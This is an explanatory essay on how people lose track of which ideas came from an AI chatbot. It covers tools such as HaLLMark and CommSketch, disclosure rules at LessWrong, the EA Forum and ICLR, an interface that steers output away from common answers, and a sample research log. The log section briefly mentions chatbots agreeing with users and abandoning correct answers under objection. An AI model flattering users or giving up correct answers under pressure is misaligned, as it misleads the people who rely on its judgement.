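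### Recording the work as it happens

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, a writing program that records what the AI contributed. It has a text editor next to a GPT-4 chat. When a writer pastes part of a reply into the text, the program colours it orange and links it to the prompt that produced it. A timeline shows when the writer typed and when they asked the AI for something, and a pie chart shows how much of the text came from the writer and how much from the AI.

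Thirteen creative writers each spent 20 minutes writing a short story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes writing another with a simpler program that offered GPT-4 and a list of past prompts. The table shows the averages, and ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Plain program | HaLLMark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the story copied from the AI | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Prompts asking for new content | 5.7 | 6.3 |
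| Comfort with publishing under one's own name | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Usefulness for telling others about AI use | 3.1 | 6.3 |

Writers asked the AI for about as much new content with HaLLMark as without it, but they copied less of that content. Hoque and colleagues think seeing the AI's share gave writers more control. But HaLLMark counts a sentence as the writer's own once the writer has reworded it, so writers could easily shrink the AI's share, shown in orange, by rewording its sentences. One writer said the display "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine".

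In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people most often claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own when they had put those ideas into their own words. A writer who rewords the AI's sentences to improve a pie chart may therefore be more likely to forget where the ideas came from. This is a guess, because the HaLLMark study didn't test writers' memory afterward.

HaLLMark has a green label for text that the AI influenced, which writers must apply themselves. They applied it to 3.0% of their text. Together, the labeled and copied text made up 6.5%, less than half the share copied with the plain program, but this figure depends on writers noticing the AI's influence and admitting it.

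The writers did not find the tracking burdensome, but some had other concerns. One worried that readers would pick the text apart if they could see everything, and another didn't want readers to reduce a story to a percentage. Publishers could also use such a tool to police writers, though it wouldn't work very well because writers can edit their own history.

### Who typed it and who thought of it

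A program can record who typed a sentence because typing and pasting happen on the computer, but it cannot record what the writer was thinking. Hoque and colleagues tried to detect the AI's influence automatically by measuring how much a rewritten passage overlapped with the AI's replies and by running OpenAI's detector for AI-written text. Neither method was reliable enough, so the green label is manual.

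Even someone who reads the whole exchange may not be able to trace an idea to a single source. *A Taxonomy of Human–MLLM Interaction in Early-Stage Sketch-Based Design Ideation* (2026) sorted the work of 12 designers by who was leading. The lead kept shifting between the designer and the AI in 34.8% of cases, and the designer worked without the AI in only 6.2%. One designer sketched a toaster oven and asked the AI for a critique. The AI suggested a sleeker, more modern look, and the designer then wrote prompts that specified materials and dimensions. Someone checking a log of who typed what would credit the designer with the materials, even though the designer chose them to carry out the AI's suggestion.

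It helps to record the history of each idea, not just the final text. *CommSketch* (2026) has participants confirm what counts as one idea, then classifies everything that went into it as human-only, human-led, AI-led or "co-evolution", in which each side builds on the other. These labels are more informative than the percentage of words each side wrote, though someone still has to judge each case.

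Other tools keep an idea's history visible while people work. *IdeationWeb* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lays out design ideas in something like a mind map, so designers can follow how an idea changed over several rounds without scrolling through a chat. The paper reports that a user study supported the approach and found better collaboration and creativity. Neither outcome is the same as being able to say later whose idea something was.

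FlexMind, a tool by Yang, Mohanty and Lin, also records some of the reasoning. Users work through chains that lead from an idea to a drawback and then to a way around it. These chains help explain why an idea changed, which a record of typing can't do.

People can feel like the author of an idea that came from the model, so designs that increase their sense of ownership, such as a chatbot that asks questions, don't replace any of these records.

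### Writing it down from the start

Zindulka and colleagues advise people to save drafts as they work and note how they used AI, including where the ideas came from. Teachers and reviewers could ask for these notes along with the finished work. According to the University of Bayreuth press release, documenting the process from the outset is "more effective" than asking students about it afterwards.

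That is sensible advice, but the experiment didn't test it. Participants had no chat histories or notes, because the researchers wanted to measure memory alone. Someone who checks a good log will do better than someone who guesses, but people may not check, since Zindulka's participants were confident even when they were wrong. People who know a log exists might also pay less attention to where ideas come from.

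Zindulka and colleagues also suggest changes to chatbots. A program could show the AI's text in a distinctive colour, or keep a separate screen for generating ideas. At present, a chatbot asked to proofread a paragraph may also add a new argument. Both changes fit the theory that people use visual and other details to work out where a memory came from, but the experiment tested neither.

### What authors have to disclose

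The forums where alignment researchers post their work mostly regulate the use of AI-written text. Since March 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put text in labelled blocks if an AI wrote it, even if a person edited it afterwards, or if an AI substantially revised it. But the rule exempts text that a person wrote using arguments "developed with LLM assistance", so a researcher who gets a research direction from Claude and writes it up in her own words doesn't have to mention Claude.

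The moderators' main reason is that readers want to know what the author believes. If someone asks why an author is so confident about a claim, "I didn't write that sentence" is a poor answer. This is a good reason to label wording, but such labels miss the case in which people most often mistake the AI's idea for their own. One LessWrong commenter said that knowing whether an AI had helped develop the arguments was "way more important" than knowing who wrote the words.

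The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, used to require authors to disclose AI writing. Some people added disclosures they didn't need, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. In July 2026 the moderators replaced the requirement with automatic labels, ranging from no label to "~Entirely AI Written", based on the detector Pangram. The labels don't depend on authors' honesty or memory, but a text detector can't show where an idea came from.

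Machine-learning conferences ask more about the research itself. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit. Authors must also answer questions about AI use on the submission form, and they have a list of the research tasks they must report. ICLR's 2026 policy statement had already named "research ideation" as one of the ways scientists use language models. In 2025, NeurIPS, another large conference, didn't require authors to declare using a model if it helped only with writing, editing or formatting and didn't affect the method, rigour or originality of the work. A research idea from a model seems to fall outside that exemption.

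Journals and publishers were less consistent when Hoque and colleagues reviewed their policies in 2023. *Nature* told authors to report AI use in the methods section but didn't specify what to report. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs major conferences on language technology, wanted authors to acknowledge new ideas from an AI even if they used none of its text. Some of these rules have probably changed since.

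A rule that covers ideas is closer to what readers need, but it relies on authors remembering. An author may fill in the disclosure form months after the conversation that produced the idea, and by then even an honest disclosure will often be incomplete unless the author has kept notes.

### Showing people the usual answer

People can't learn from a log that hundreds of others got the same suggestion. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes an interface designed to show this. It sends the user's question to a model 12 times, turns the answers into vectors and finds their centre. It then plots the answers on a map, where a "Yellow Zone" marks where they cluster. A slider lets the user ask for something further away.

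The slider changes how the program picks each word. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the program combines the scores from a larger and a smaller version of the same model:

new score = larger model's score − λ × smaller model's score

Here λ is the slider setting. The program most heavily penalises words to which both models give a high probability, so the text moves away from what models usually write. It also penalises phrases that kept recurring in the 12 answers, and it blocks very unlikely words to keep the text readable.

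Khan and Wester tested several settings of λ on 30 prompts. For brainstorming prompts, raising λ from 0 to 1.2 doubled the average distance from the usual answers, from 0.16 to 0.33. The new answers also differed more from one another, with the average distance between them rising from 0.24 to 0.40. This matters for groups, which would gain nothing if everyone replaced the usual answer with the same alternative. For story prompts, variety rose from 0.40 to 0.50 when λ was 1.2 but fell to 0.42 at the strongest setting.

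How far an answer is from the usual one is a poor measure of whether it is a good idea, or even an idea at all. When the researchers kept the subtraction but switched off the readability controls, the brainstorming answers scored about 0.9 on distance, compared with 0.16 for ordinary output, but they were close to gibberish.

Sixteen people then read finished answers from four versions of the system. They rated the λ = 1.2 version more useful than ordinary output (3.6 versus 3.1 out of 5) and more coherent. They also rated it more original, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.062). The study shows that a model's text can become more varied without readers finding it less useful or coherent. Because nobody wrote or developed anything with the tool, it can't show whether people who use the interface have more varied ideas.

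The map confused people. Before anyone explained the Yellow Zone, only four of the 16 understood that it marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. A user who makes that mistake would pick the most common idea, thinking it was the best. Khan and Wester recommend plain labels such as "common".

The slider needs direct access to a model's word scores, which an ordinary chatbot window doesn't provide, but anyone can do the first part by hand. A researcher who likes a suggestion could open 12 new chats, with no history or personal settings, ask the plain question in each and count how often the suggestion comes back. If it appears ten times, other people have probably received it too. If it never appears, it may still be fairly common, because a model that gives the idea 22% of the time would miss it in all 12 chats about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

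### Asking several models

Another common suggestion is to ask models from several companies. This is easy to do but may not add much variety, because these models tend to give similar answers to open questions. No experiment seems to have compared the ideas of people who used one model with those of people who used several.

There is also a risk that a researcher will count agreement between Claude and Gemini as two independent judgements.

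There is better evidence for asking one model for many ideas at once, at least as a way to make the model's own list more varied. Giving each member of a group a different vague direction might also help, but it has had mixed results with teams of AI agents, and nobody seems to have tested it on people brainstorming.

### A log for a five-turn brainstorm

A log doesn't need special software. For example, a researcher who wants to know why chatbots abandon correct answers when users object could write down the ideas she already has before she opens the chat, then add a line whenever the plan changes.

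| When | Idea or change | Where it came from | Why she kept or dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first prompt | A: Models give in more often late in a long chat | Her own, after a demo went wrong | Kept: she has seen it happen |
| Before the first prompt | B: Models give up right answers as easily as wrong ones | A colleague's talk | Kept: quick to test |
| Turn 1 | For A, pad the short chats with neutral text so that only length differs from the topic | Model, when she asked for flaws | Kept: her old chats did vary in topic |
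| Turn 2 | Train the model on answers that stand firm | Model, in a list that also mentioned confidence | Dropped: already published, and 9 of 12 new chats suggested it |
| Turn 3 | For B, ask how sure the model is before the user objects | Hers, prompted by the list in turn 2 | Kept: shows whether models give in when they are unsure |
| Turn 4 | Add objections that contain no argument | Model | Kept: separates giving in to reasons from giving in to pressure |
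| Turn 5 | Drop A and test only B | Hers, and the model agreed | Kept: A needs ten times as many runs |

In the final plan, the question came from a colleague, the objections without arguments came from the model, and the confidence measure came from the researcher after the model had mentioned confidence. A saved chat would not have included the colleague's contribution, because that conversation took place before the chat began.

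Turn 3 is the entry she would be most likely to misattribute later. She typed the idea and worked it out, so she would probably remember it as entirely hers. The log shows that the model mentioned confidence first, but not whether she would have thought of it anyway.

The last column is there partly so that she doesn't count the model's praise as a reason. In turn 5 the model agreed with her, as chatbots tend to, but she dropped A because of the cost. If the model's praise is all she can write down for an idea, she doesn't yet have a reason to keep it.

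She should paste the model's suggestions into the log word for word, with a link to the chat, and shorten them only for a summary like this one. If she paraphrases them, she might be more likely to remember the model's ideas as her own, even if the log credits them correctly. She also needs to search for earlier papers, since "model" in the third column doesn't show where the model got the idea.

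Each change adds a line or two to the log, which is manageable for five turns but tedious for fifty. In a long chat, it would make sense to record only the changes that are still in place at the end of the day.

The list she makes before the first prompt has the most evidence, from the experiment by Qin and colleagues on thinking first. It is only plausible that the columns for origins and reasons help. Researchers could test them by repeating the Bayreuth experiment with half the participants keeping a log, then asking everyone about their ideas a week later without access to the log. If the people who kept a log did better, writing down the source would have improved their memory; otherwise, the log would still be useful to people who consult it.
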